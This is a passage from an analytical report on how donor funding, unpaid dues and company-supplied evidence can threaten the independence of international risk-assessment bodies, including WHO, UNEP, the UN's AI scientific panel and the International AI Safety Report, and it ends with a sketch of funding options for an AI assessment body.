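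The members have also tried to steer the voluntary contributions that they cannot replace. Until 2013 the World Health Assembly approved only the part of the budget that dues paid for. Since then it has approved the whole budget, and Daugirdas describes how its resolutions came to set a ceiling on voluntary money in each of six areas of work. A ceiling can stop a donor from expanding a favourite subject beyond what the members agreed, but it cannot raise money for an area that no donor wants to fund.

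### Money without instructions

Core gifts and pooled funds both weaken the link between a donor and a topic. In a pooled fund, several donors pay into one account, and a committee or the staff allocates the money. If twelve governments pay for river sampling through such a fund, none of them can cancel it alone.

Donors have mostly declined to give this way. WHO opened its core voluntary account around 2004, but in 2016–17 the account attracted 4% of all voluntary money, so staff began asking donors to loosen their earmarks a little instead. Across the UN system, according to Secretary-General Guterres's report *Shifting Paradigms*, core voluntary money makes up less than 15% of contributions, and pooled instruments make up 10% of voluntary contributions. Guterres wants to make both cheaper for donors than separate projects and to give core donors more publicity.

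Core funding also seems to fall most when governments make cuts. Hendra reports that core contributions to the UN system fell by 27% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, while total contributions for development and humanitarian work were on course to fall by about 12%. A finance ministry can cut a core grant without naming anything that will close, but if it cuts an earmarked grant, somebody has to tell the specific recipient, such as a clinic.

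Removing formal earmarks does not remove donors' wishes, either, as the "preferences" in the World Bank's shared trust funds showed.

UNEP goes further than most bodies by suggesting how much each member should contribute to its core fund, the Environment Fund. It has done this since the early 2000s, starting from the scale used to set UN dues. The suggested amounts give officials in small countries a figure to take to their finance ministries, and let everyone see which rich governments pay much less than suggested. The system should bring in more donors and more unearmarked money, making UNEP less vulnerable to threats to withdraw funding and less constrained by earmarks.

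Daugirdas considers UNEP's system of suggested contributions the most sophisticated effort of its kind, and notes that it worked in its initial phases but less well in recent years. Its weakness is that a government can ignore its suggested amount without penalty and, in the same year, give UNEP a larger sum for a project of the government's own choosing.

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses the state of nature much as the IPCC assesses the climate, has a stricter rule. Donors to its trust fund may not set conditions or steer its work, and they may earmark money only for activities that the member governments have already approved. Even then, the members or their elected bureau must agree to the gift.

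The rule covers cash better than in-kind support. Governments host and pay for some of the small offices that support IPBES assessments, so a member with a strong interest in a subject can still support work on it by providing staff. The rule also cannot make governments contribute. IPBES has a small budget that relies heavily on European governments, and in January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave. Member governments also approve the summaries line by line, so a government that wants a milder sentence can seek one during approval without making a donation.

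### Refusing companies and refusing conditions

In 2016 WHO's members adopted a framework for its dealings with companies, foundations, campaign groups and universities. Under it, WHO may not accept money or in-kind help from companies for its normative work, which means setting standards and identifying best practices. This blocks the most obvious way for a company to buy a finding, so a drinks manufacturer, for example, cannot pay for the guideline on sugar.

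But the ban would have made no difference in 2003, because the Sugar Association had given WHO nothing and took its complaint to Congress. An industry can still work through its government, and Daugirdas points out that WHO has no equivalent rule for governments' money. The framework also treats charitable foundations separately from companies, so the ban does not apply to the Gates Foundation. And if a drug company pays $1 million to train nurses, WHO can shift $1 million of its own flexible money from training to guidelines. The company has no say over the guidelines, but the people writing them may know that it is paying for the nurses.

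WHO's constitution allows it to accept a gift only if the donor's conditions fit its objectives and policies. WHO's members have delegated that judgement to the Director-General, and the legal office screens the agreements. Some donor governments have tried to stop WHO from spending their money in countries they had sanctioned, and some have asked it to hire their citizens for the projects they funded.

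A WHO lawyer can strike out a clause that lets a donor approve a report before publication, but not an unwritten expectation that the report will be favourable. WHO has no written list of forbidden conditions, so which ones it accepts depends heavily on the individual lawyer and on how badly WHO needs the money.

Legal review of grant agreements is hard to judge as a safeguard because nobody publishes the clauses that lawyers reject. The nearest evidence comes from the UN's auditors, who sampled 89 grant agreements for their report on 2021. They found that 17 contained provisions that did not fully comply with the UN's legal framework (Miranda Hita, 2025, *Review of donor-led assessments of United Nations system organizations*). Lawyers had either missed these provisions, never seen them or let them through.

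### Several donors, and a public list of them

According to Daugirdas, WHO officials who run standard-setting offices also try to avoid depending on a single donor for a project. The rule for yielding to threats shows why this helps. Suppose a guideline on mercury costs $2 million and the head of the body values one disputed paragraph at $500,000. If a single donor pays for everything and there is a 40% chance that it will leave over the paragraph, the expected loss is $800,000, so the head cuts the paragraph. If five donors pay $400,000 each and one objects, with the same 40% chance of leaving, the expected loss is only $160,000, so the head keeps it.

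If all five object together, the expected loss is $800,000 again, so relying on five governments with mercury mines is little better than relying on one. WHO has had some success in finding new donors. Anderson counts 44 first-time voluntary contributors by May 2025, most of them low-income or middle-income countries, but most of the money probably still comes from the same donors as before. WHO still faced a gap of $1.5 billion or more in its new budget.

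Outsiders cannot tell how often WHO's officials manage to find several donors for a standard. WHO and the UN human rights office each publish the names of their donors and the amounts they gave every year. Both separate earmarked from other money, but neither reveals what the earmarks were or what else the donors required.

If journalists could read funding agreements, some donors would hesitate to include improper requests, though disclosure would not prevent such requests. It would also let researchers check whether a body treats a subject differently after its sponsor changes. But donors might stop putting their demands in writing. Daugirdas notes that informal "gentlemen's agreements" are already fairly common at international organisations.

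### Why Daugirdas wants written rules

WHO has a formal rule against taking company money, but most of these protections are informal practices, such as seeking several donors and relying on its lawyers' judgment of which donor conditions are acceptable. Daugirdas argues that informal practices are not enough, because outsiders cannot examine them and offices in the same body may unknowingly follow different ones.

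Exceptions also accumulate. Daugirdas borrows the phrase "normalization of deviance" from the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore to describe how a risk that officials once debated seriously becomes routine after they have taken it a few times. A manager might accept a single donor for one urgent guideline, then for another nearly as urgent, until staff forget there was a rule.

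The pressure to make exceptions is strong because the body asks for money from a weak position. An official who refuses a condition may lose the contribution to a rival organisation and annoy a member state. Temporary staff make the problem worse, because someone who will leave in two years has less time to learn the habits and less reason to defend them. People without staff contracts made up more than half of WHO's workforce, according to UN inspectors' figures that Daugirdas cites, which are now over a decade old.

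Daugirdas suggests that written rules could list forbidden conditions, set a minimum number of donors for a project or cap the share that one donor may pay. They could also name the official who must approve any exception. Daugirdas does not draft the rules, arguing that outsiders know too little about current practice and that it should be published first. Disclosing it only to members would probably not prompt enough discussion.

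Bodies compete for the same donors, so the one with the strictest rules may lose money to the others. Written rules can also go unread. Daugirdas therefore points to the World Bank's lending rules, which the Bank backs with random audits and a body that hears complaints from people harmed by breaches. A scientist whose paragraph was removed would need a similar place to complain.

A review by Miranda Hita, an inspector at the Joint Inspection Unit, which evaluates organisations across the UN, supports much of this. Miranda Hita asked 28 of those organisations about donors' demands for extra audits, reports, investigations and the like, and sorted the demands into seven kinds. UNEP reported all seven, WHO and the UN human rights office five each, and the IAEA, which relies much more on dues, only two.

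UN organisations have no formally agreed rules on which donor conditions to accept, and Miranda Hita found that competition for shrinking funds was leading them to accept onerous ones. No organisation seemed to have a system for telling its governing body about the most significant conditions, even after accepting them. A board may therefore include both the donor that set a condition and governments that have never heard of it.

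Some donor demands could affect findings indirectly. Funding agreements increasingly allow donors to freeze money as soon as they learn of suspected misconduct, before any investigation. Donors have good reason to worry about theft, but a government that dislikes a report could use such a clause as an excuse to freeze funding. Some donors also invite UN staff to report misconduct directly to them, which makes those staff answerable to donors as well as to the UN.

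The donors' argument has merit. Several large donors told the inspector that they did not fully trust the organisations' internal auditors. Nearly half of the organisations do not publish their internal audit reports, and auditors who sample a whole organisation's transactions cannot vouch for one grant. Some organisations admitted that donors' demands had improved their privacy standards and environmental safeguards.

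The inspector's review covers oversight conditions but does not test whether any of them altered a finding. Many organisations did not hand over their donor agreements, so even the inspector could not read all the terms. The unit had made 13 recommendations in 2017. Most organisations accepted them and reported carrying them out, but Miranda Hita found evidence that most had implemented only two.

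The 2025 review makes seven more recommendations, most due by the end of 2027. Managers would report the main donor conditions to their governing bodies, and new agreements would recognise members' duty to respect an organisation's independence. The recommendations will probably achieve little if organisations again grade their own progress.

### When members do not pay their dues

Daugirdas also argues that gifts leave a body less vulnerable when members withhold their dues. This objection applies to every plan to protect findings with fees, and a lot of evidence for it has emerged in 2025 and 2026.

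When the United States joined WHO in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that the country first paid its dues for the current year in full. The United States gave notice in January 2025 and left in January 2026. This gave WHO a year to plan its cuts, but the United States had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025, as Hendra wrote in *The perfect UN financing storm has arrived* (2025). WHO lost 2,371 of the 9,401 staff it had at the start of 2025 and reduced its headquarters from 76 departments to 34, according to *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026).

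The American deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, defended the decision by accusing WHO of ignoring a warning from Taiwan about the Wuhan pneumonia at the end of 2019. He was in effect complaining that WHO had been too soft on another member. A body that softens a finding to keep one government's goodwill can lose funding from another.

China has not filled the funding gap left by the US withdrawal from the WHO. It is now the largest payer of dues, but its voluntary giving stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). 林 found no record of any specific payment from the $500 million that China promised 17 months earlier, and Anderson noted at the time that the sum might include China's higher dues.

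The United States remains a member of the United Nations itself but has run up a debt to it. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) cites Congressional Research Service figures for 30 September 2026: $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. Part of the peacekeeping debt long predates the current dispute, because Congress capped the American share at 25% in 1994 and the UN now bills 26.15%. The administration is also withdrawing from more than 30 UN bodies.

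The regular-budget debt had been $2.04 billion earlier in the year, so the United States seems to have paid about $725 million over the summer. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* had reported that plan in August. The payment followed the American offer to pay in return for nine reforms, but it may also have been made to keep the American vote in the General Assembly. A member loses its vote once it owes two years' dues, which for the United States meant about $4.5 billion in 2025, by Hendra's figures. Without the payment, its total debt would have been nearly $5 billion.

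The UN has been close to running out of cash. In January 2026 Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". On 1 July the UN's budget chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned that operations could break down in September if either the United States or China paid late, and that the money would be nearly gone by the end of December even if both paid on time (Внешнеэкономические связи, *ООН рискует к осени остаться без денег*, 2026). India told the UN in October that unpaid dues were "unacceptably high" (The New Indian Express, *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026*, 2026).

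Members had already cut the regular budget for 2026 to $3.45 billion, and the UN abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that these cuts address spending but not income. If a member that owes 22% of the budget pays nothing, cutting the budget by a tenth reduces the shortfall by only a tenth.

An old accounting rule made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to return unspent money to its members by reducing their later bills, even if it had never received that money. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly agreed, on a trial basis, that the UN will return unspent funds only when it has the cash, as Guterres explained in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*.

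Suppose the budget is $100 million every year, one member owes 22% and never pays, and the UN spends what it receives. In the first year, the UN collects and spends $78 million. Under the old rule, it then counts $22 million as unspent and takes that off members' bills for the next year. The real credits arrive later than the table shows.

| Year | Bills under the old rule | Cash received | Bills under the new rule | Cash received |
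|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | $78m | $100m | $78m |
| 2 | $78m | $61m | $100m | $78m |
| 3 | $61m | $47m | $100m | $78m |

Over three years the old rule costs the UN an extra $48 million, because members who are willing to pay receive smaller bills. The new rule stops this extra loss but does not recover any of the missing 22%. It could still help protect findings a little, because a member that threatens to withhold its dues can now do less damage.

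### A fee from one state or gifts from many

Fees are spread no more widely among payers than gifts are among donors. The United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget, China 20% and Japan 6.9%. The squares of those three shares add up to 0.093, so the budget is at least as concentrated as if eleven countries paid equally. By the same measure, WHO's voluntary income in 2024 was as concentrated as if it came from sixteen equal donors. A formula based on wealth gives the two largest economies a great deal of power, and without the United States, WHO depends even more on China's dues.

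When the United States decided to stop paying both gifts and dues, the gifts ended within weeks and it owed nothing for them. But its unpaid dues became a debt, and it paid some of that debt more than a year later.

Having many donors also helped less than it should have, because the donors cut their funding at the same time. According to Hendra, aid from rich democracies fell by 23% in 2025, and the five largest providers accounted for almost 96% of the fall. UN members cut the regular budget for 2026 by only about 9%, although some have been slow to pay their share of even the smaller budget.

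A government's threat to withhold money matters more for a body's findings than its departure does. A government that leaves for its own reasons can wreck the body's laboratories and monitoring, but afterwards it has no contribution left to withhold and can only offer to return. One that stays and attaches conditions to part of its dues can use the same money as leverage every year. The nine reforms that the United States asked for concerned how the UN runs itself, but a later list could include changes to a report.

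For the people who write findings, a fee is still better than a gift, even when it comes from a state that may leave. The state cannot choose which questions the body studies, and its only threat, to leave or stop paying, is public and affects the whole body. Gifts from many donors suit work that can grow and shrink, such as emergency relief. But the advantage of a fee shrinks as one member's share grows, and it disappears if the body has too little cash to survive a year in which that member does not pay. The IAEA faced this danger in the summer of 2026.

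## How today's AI risk assessments are paid for

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, the UN's newest risk-assessing body, has no members it can bill, unlike the IAEA. The General Assembly approved no new money when it created the Panel in August 2025, so the Panel relies on staff lent by UN offices and on donations from any willing donor.

The Panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they write a report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and they may add shorter briefs. A single government pays for the International AI Safety Report, the only other international assessment of AI with similar standing.

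### The terms of the founding resolution

The UN General Assembly founded the Panel with the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which deals with money in only two short paragraphs. In one, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to find staff for the Panel "within existing resources", the usual UN phrase for a task without a budget. In the other, it encourages states, companies, financial institutions, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

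Existing resources were an unreliable source of funding, because the UN cut thousands of posts four months later. When the regular budget shrinks, donations have to pay for more of the work.

An AI company could therefore help fund the body that assesses its products, provided the gift was public. WHO refuses company money for the comparable work of setting standards. The resolution also leaves open how much the public should learn about a gift, so publishing the donor's name seems to be enough, even without the amount or the terms.

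The rules on members' interests have similar gaps. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and keep the disclosures up to date if appointed. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish them, and it has no rule on when a member with a conflict should stay out of a discussion. No more than two members may share an employer or a nationality, but there is no limit on the total number from industry. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had recommended a main committee with no direct ties to industry or government, and at most three industry-linked experts in each working group.

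The gaps are partly a result of the negotiations. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke describes representing a bloc of 134 developing countries in those talks. Almost everyone wanted to protect the Panel from technology companies, but governments disagreed about protecting it from governments. The developing countries wanted a modest role in guiding its administration and a larger one in nominating experts, and the richer countries refused. The governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text. At the IPCC and IPBES, a meeting of all member governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest and review, but the Panel's chairs have to write their own.

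The vagueness also has an advantage, which is that governments do not approve the Panel's summary line by line, as they do at the IPCC, so no delegation can hold up a sentence. But governments still have power over the Panel through the Assembly, which appoints its members and may reconsider its terms during a review due in 2027. A group of governments that disliked the Panel's reports could end or rewrite its mandate, even if they had never paid for it.

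### What the Panel disclosed in July 2026

On the last page of the first report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published on 1 July, the Panel's secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a grant-maker set up by the founder of eBay, for "financial and in-kind contributions". It adds that the Panel could not have done its work without them. The page gives no amounts or conditions, and does not separate money from help in kind.

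Calculating the Panel's donor exposure requires knowing how much each donor gave, but with four donors, its concentration index must be at least 0.25, the value if all four gave the same amount. If one gave 70% and the others 10% each, the index would be 0.52, about the same as for two equal donors. WHO's index is equivalent to about sixteen equal donors. The Panel's costs are probably small, though, so replacing a donor would be much easier than it was for WHO.

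The same page lists two staff members who work on "Fundraising & Logistics" and three from the UN University, a research body, who help with editing and drafting. All of them belong to a secretariat coordinated by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for digital technology. According to a footnote, the drafters answer to the Panel on content and to their university on administration, to keep the Panel scientifically independent. They must still share what they write with the rest of the secretariat.

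This arrangement is sensible because it stops fundraisers from telling drafters what to write. But the official who needs the donors' money may still see an awkward paragraph before the donors do. Ban Ki-moon was in a worse position over Yemen because he could also change the list. The donor page is also incomplete. The UN University depends on its own voluntary funding, and its donors paid part of the drafting cost but do not appear on the page.

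According to Oweke, member states did not want to give the secretariat to Gill's office and preferred to draw on all the UN agencies that work on AI. The office coordinates it anyway, although nine staff from other parts of the UN served as rapporteurs. Oweke also says UN agencies compete for mandates and a shrinking pool of donations. This competition gives the office its own reasons to keep the Panel's donors happy, even if the experts never think about the donors.

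The Panel did name the countries that dominate AI, the United States and China, which are also the two most powerful members of the UN. It reported that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and that their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. It warned that such concentration could "enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability".

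These findings are a weak test of donor influence because neither country is a donor. A better test would be a finding that embarrassed Germany, Japan, Spain or the Omidyar Network. The closest the executive summary comes is a remark that "a small number of countries" control critical inputs for AI chips. Japan is one of them, but the summary does not name any. The omission probably doesn't reflect donor influence, since there is little embarrassing about supplying chip-makers and a summary has to be short.

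### The Panel's critics and the UN's answer

Within a week of the report's publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that naming donors was "not the same as managing their influence". They wanted the amounts and conditions of the funding disclosed, along with every member's declaration of interests. They pointed out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. They also found it awkward that three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth were paying for warnings about concentrated wealth and power.

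Tucker and colleagues wrote that none of this was evidence of capture. Their complaint about the contents also gives little sign of softening, since they thought the Panel had given too much space to the most advanced models and to catastrophic risks, and too little to the harm existing systems already do. They traced this emphasis to the research interests of prominent members, not to the donors, and asked the Panel to explain how it ranked its topics. Their proposals include a conflict-of-interest committee, pooled funding in place of earmarked national gifts, and a clear separation from Gill's office. The Panel has not said whether its present gifts are earmarked.

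The critics disclosed connections of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, the website that published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Omidyar also funds the Panel, so the publication of such a sharp attack is a small piece of evidence that a grant need not stop an outlet from criticizing other projects its funder supports.

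The United Nations describes its safeguards in its *FAQ* about the Panel. Members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Members have also promised, as UN experts on mission, not to take instructions from any government or other source.

Most of these rules protect the Panel against being told what to write, and they appear strong in that respect. They offer less protection against members or staff avoiding what they guess a donor would dislike, because nobody has to give an instruction. Disclosure could help, but only if somebody reads the declarations and can act on them, and outsiders cannot do that while the declarations stay private.

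In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after Byline Times, a British news outlet, exposed the ties. That position is more awkward for the UN than the one in its *FAQ*. A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to be partial, but to show that the Panel softened its findings, an investigator would also have to find a passage that changed because of the conflict.

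One financial tie of this kind was already public. In April 2024 the Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it and two other foundations had bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* puts the joint purchase at $7.5 million, less than 1% of the $884 million sale, and Omidyar's part at $1.5 million. Omidyar described the purchase as support for the responsible development of AI. It may have sold the shares since, but if it kept them, they are probably worth many times what it paid, because Anthropic's valuation has risen so much.

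Such an investor could benefit from either mild or alarming findings. Milder warnings about AI in general might help every developer. But Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, so alarming findings could help it against competitors, especially if they led to rules it already met. A donor with shares in one company might prefer a report that was critical of the industry but did not mention that company.

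Critics complained that the Panel's wording was vague about who was responsible. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) praises one sentence on page 38, which calls decisions about design and deployment the main causes of harm, but objects to how the report treats human responsibility more generally. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, argues that comparing countries hides the real winners, a small set of private corporations. However, forty experts who have to agree on a text in four months might write vaguely without any donor in mind. The executive summary does mention concentration in "a small number of firms".

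### The American vote

The Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus, but it appointed the members in February 2026 by a recorded vote, which the United States had requested, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The appointment passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

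The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the Panel went far beyond the UN's remit and expertise and that the UN should not dictate how AI is governed, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She said the United States would work with like-minded countries instead and wanted to speed up innovation.

The United States was objecting to the Panel's existence. The Panel had not yet met, so the United States cannot have been punishing it for a finding. The Panel is not supposed to make rules, which weakens the complaint about dictating governance, although governments created it to inform a yearly UN meeting on AI governance. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are among its members.

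By voting against the Panel, the United States may have made it freer to write about the country, which gives the Panel no donations it could withdraw. But the United States must still pay 22% of the UN's regular budget, which funds some of the staff lent to the Panel, so paying late could hurt the Panel along with the rest of the UN. The United States also has authority over the companies that hold most of the evidence.

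### A report with one sponsor

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and about 30 countries and several international organisations nominated advisers who commented on drafts. The secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

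| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | UN General Assembly, 2025 | British government, after its 2023 summit |
| Known support | UN offices, Germany, Japan, Spain, Omidyar Network Fund | British government |
| Secretariat | UN digital office, with staff from other UN bodies | UK AI Security Institute |
| Who decides the text | The 40 members | The writers, under the chair |
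| American position in 2026 | Voted against the members | Did not back the report |

Britain's share of the report's donor funding must be close to 100%, as high as the United States' share of FEWS NET's. The report's main protection is that its writers have full discretion over the content. Governments can comment on drafts but cannot veto a sentence. The Panel has the same rule, and its strength depends on whether a sponsor who dislikes the result would still pay for the next edition.

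Britain has its own interests in AI. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and in 2025 the government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using AI in public services. The AI Security Institute, which houses the report's secretariat, also needs companies' cooperation to test their models before release. A harsh passage about one of these companies could therefore inconvenience the institute, although nobody has shown that the institute has ever asked the writers to change one.

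A sponsor can have more influence over scope. The 2026 edition concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems, a narrower range than the first. The British government had made a similar shift in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the narrower scope may equally reflect the arrival of the UN Panel, which covers the wider range of risks, or the interests of the report's writers, many of whom study advanced systems.

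The United States backed the first edition but not the second. Its reasons are less clear than for the vote at the UN, because it may have objected to the contents or to taking part in any such international exercise. The report lost little or no money as a result, but the government with the most influence over the leading developers was not among those endorsing the findings.

### Companies as donors of evidence

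Both assessments depend on AI companies for information, even when the companies pay them nothing. Experts need to know what a model can do, how people misuse it and how well its safeguards work, and much of this information exists only inside the company that built the model. Supplying it is a contribution in kind, which the company can usually stop at will.

Some of the evidence is open to anyone. Researchers can pay to use a released model, or download one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They need the company's permission to study an unreleased model, a version without its safeguards, or records of real misuse. The Panel noted that leading developers have begun restricting models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. This may improve safety, but it means outsiders are least able to study the most dangerous models.

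An AI company's information is as hard to replace as WHO's access to Wuhan was in January 2020. If 40 of an assessment's 100 measurements come from one developer, the assessing body depends on that developer for 40% of its measurements overall, but for close to 100% of those behind a finding about the developer's own unreleased model.

Evaluators, the organisations that test models, face this pressure most directly. Suppose an evaluator expects early access to one company's models to yield four studies a year for three years, each worth $1 million to the public. Losing access would then mean losing $12 million in public value. If a blunt paragraph in the current study is worth $1 million, then under the rule for yielding to threats the evaluator should cut it once the chance of losing access exceeds about 8%. Body A's threshold with the smelter state was 29%. If the evaluator could do half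 of the later studies with the public version of the model, its threshold would rise to about 17%.

The company also has something to lose, because journalists and regulators would notice if it dropped an evaluator after a critical report. But it can avoid that attention by being slow to renew the agreement. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises a standard for independent testing published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Bak-Coleman objects that the standard cannot deal with evaluators who want to be invited back, that its employment check overlooks recent jobs and pending offers, and that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

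An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traced the forum's links to industry and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has given heavily to work on catastrophic AI risk. For example, Page Hedley, the head of a member organisation called Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. But Hedley also helped to organise a public letter in 2025 opposing OpenAI's plans to restructure, so former employees do not necessarily favour the company. Money from people who fear an AI catastrophe might also encourage evaluators to exaggerate some dangers. Bak-Coleman, who considers claims that AI will destroy humanity to be the work of cranks, concludes that the forum's standard makes evaluations look independent when they are clearly captured. These ties and loopholes give evaluators a reason to be lenient, but they do not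 prove that any evaluation changed.

The UN Panel does not test models, so a company cannot punish it by closing an account. It depends on companies indirectly, through the content of the existing research it is mandated to summarise. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel warned about developers assessing their own systems but relied heavily on developers' benchmark scores and related forecasts for its own claims about capabilities. They want the Panel to explain how it corrects for this.

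If the Panel faithfully summarises evidence that companies have filtered, it has not softened its finding by the usual definition, because the finding matches the evidence it had, but the finding may still be wrong. The UNEP official who repeated Nigeria's figures on oil theft faced the same problem. The errors need not make AI look safer. Companies want their models to look impressive as well as harmless, so their evidence may overstate what a model can do and understate the damage it causes.

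Companies also influence which questions researchers study. Oweke notes that industry money has pushed AI research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society, and that some large technology firms have been accused of suppressing employees' unfavourable research. A panel that can only summarise existing research will therefore have much to say about performance and little about, for example, how chatbots affect their heaviest users. Earmarks had a similar effect on the attention WHO gave to diabetes.

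Governments can also cut off this source of evidence. Tucker and colleagues describe how, in June 2026, a US export-control directive compelled Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days. Any outside researcher testing either model would have had to stop. The Panel has warned that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over AI's standards and safeguards, and Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* endorses this point. Scientists who assess those models are similarly dependent.

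### Experts on company payrolls

Large American technology firms are also the main employers of four of the Panel's 40 members, by Oweke's count. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identified one as Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind. The case for including such people is strong, because few outsiders know how the largest models are built, and the other 36 members work elsewhere. But a member whose salary comes from a developer may hesitate to endorse criticism of it, even if the employer never mentions the matter.

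In September 2026 Barral told reporters that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (New Vision, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, 2026). Google would presumably agree, but so would many academics, and several of the Panel's experts said much the same. Two months earlier the Panel, with Barral as a member, had warned that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", so if company employees tried to remove that warning, they failed.

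Some UN bodies connected to the Panel have closer ties to industry than the Panel does. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which lent the Panel two rapporteurs, convened a separate AI for Good Global Commission in the same month as the Panel's report. According to Common Dreams, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce co-chairs the commission, and Amazon's is a member. In *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025), the researcher Abeba Birhane recounts that organisers of the ITU's AI for Good summit a year earlier told her, on the morning of her keynote, to change its content radically or give an interview on stage instead. This is poor evidence about the Panel, because the pressure was on a conference speaker and the ITU had no say over the Panel's conclusions, but it does suggest why critics were unwilling to take the UN's assurances on trust.

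### No draft to compare

Nobody has yet identified a passage in the UN Panel's work or the International AI Safety Report that was weakened to please a donor or a company. No draft has leaked, and no donor is known to have threatened to stop paying over a finding. Critics have documented missing figures, financial ties and a reliance on companies' evidence. These are reasons for concern about pressure, but they do not show that anyone yielded to it.

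The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. The IPCC publishes its drafts and reviewers' comments, so outsiders could see what governments cut in Berlin. Tucker and colleagues had to ask the UN Panel to publish meeting summaries, records of its deliberations and responses to expert feedback. Without these, outsiders would not notice if members in an online meeting dropped a sentence about a company. The Panel's first report is also only five months old, whereas the World Bank took more than two years to discover that its staff had altered China's score.

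The two AI assessments draw on much of the same research but have different sponsors, so a researcher could check whether the British-funded one is less critical than the UN Panel's of British policy or of companies that have agreements with Britain. Nobody seems to have tried this, and Bengio's role in both assessments and their different scopes would complicate the result. The Panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, a few months before the start of the Assembly session that may reconsider the Panel's mandate.

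## A funding plan for an AI risk assessment body

If the General Assembly reconsiders the UN Panel's terms in 2027, it could also decide how to fund the Panel, which governments avoided doing when they created it. In February 2026, at the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a reporter asked Guterres how a system with no money would support the Panel. He replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding". Suleyman and Cuéllar (2023), in an early proposal for an AI safety panel, also listed long-term funding among the issues for further discussion.

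Suppose an invented organisation, Body C, has $20 million a year to assess the risks of AI. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts the IPCC's yearly budget at roughly $9 million. Body C's budget is about twice that because it would pay for some tests of AI models as well as summarise research. Governments could finance it through membership fees, a pooled fund that limits each donor's share, an endowment, or a levy on AI developers.

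### Three ways to raise $20 million

Body C could set its members' fees using the UN's scale. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets every member's share for 2025 to 2027, mainly by national income, with a ceiling of 22% and a floor of 0.001%. On this scale, Body C would bill the United States $4.4 million a year, China $4 million, Japan $1.4 million and Tuvalu $200. The squares of all the shares add up to about 0.104, so Body C's income would be as concentrated as if it came from fewer than ten members paying equal fees.

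Suppose the pooled fund caps each donor's contribution at $2 million, which is 10% of the budget. Six governments give the maximum and sixteen others give $500,000 each. The index is then 6 × 0.10² + 16 × 0.025² = 0.07, about the same as for fourteen equal donors.

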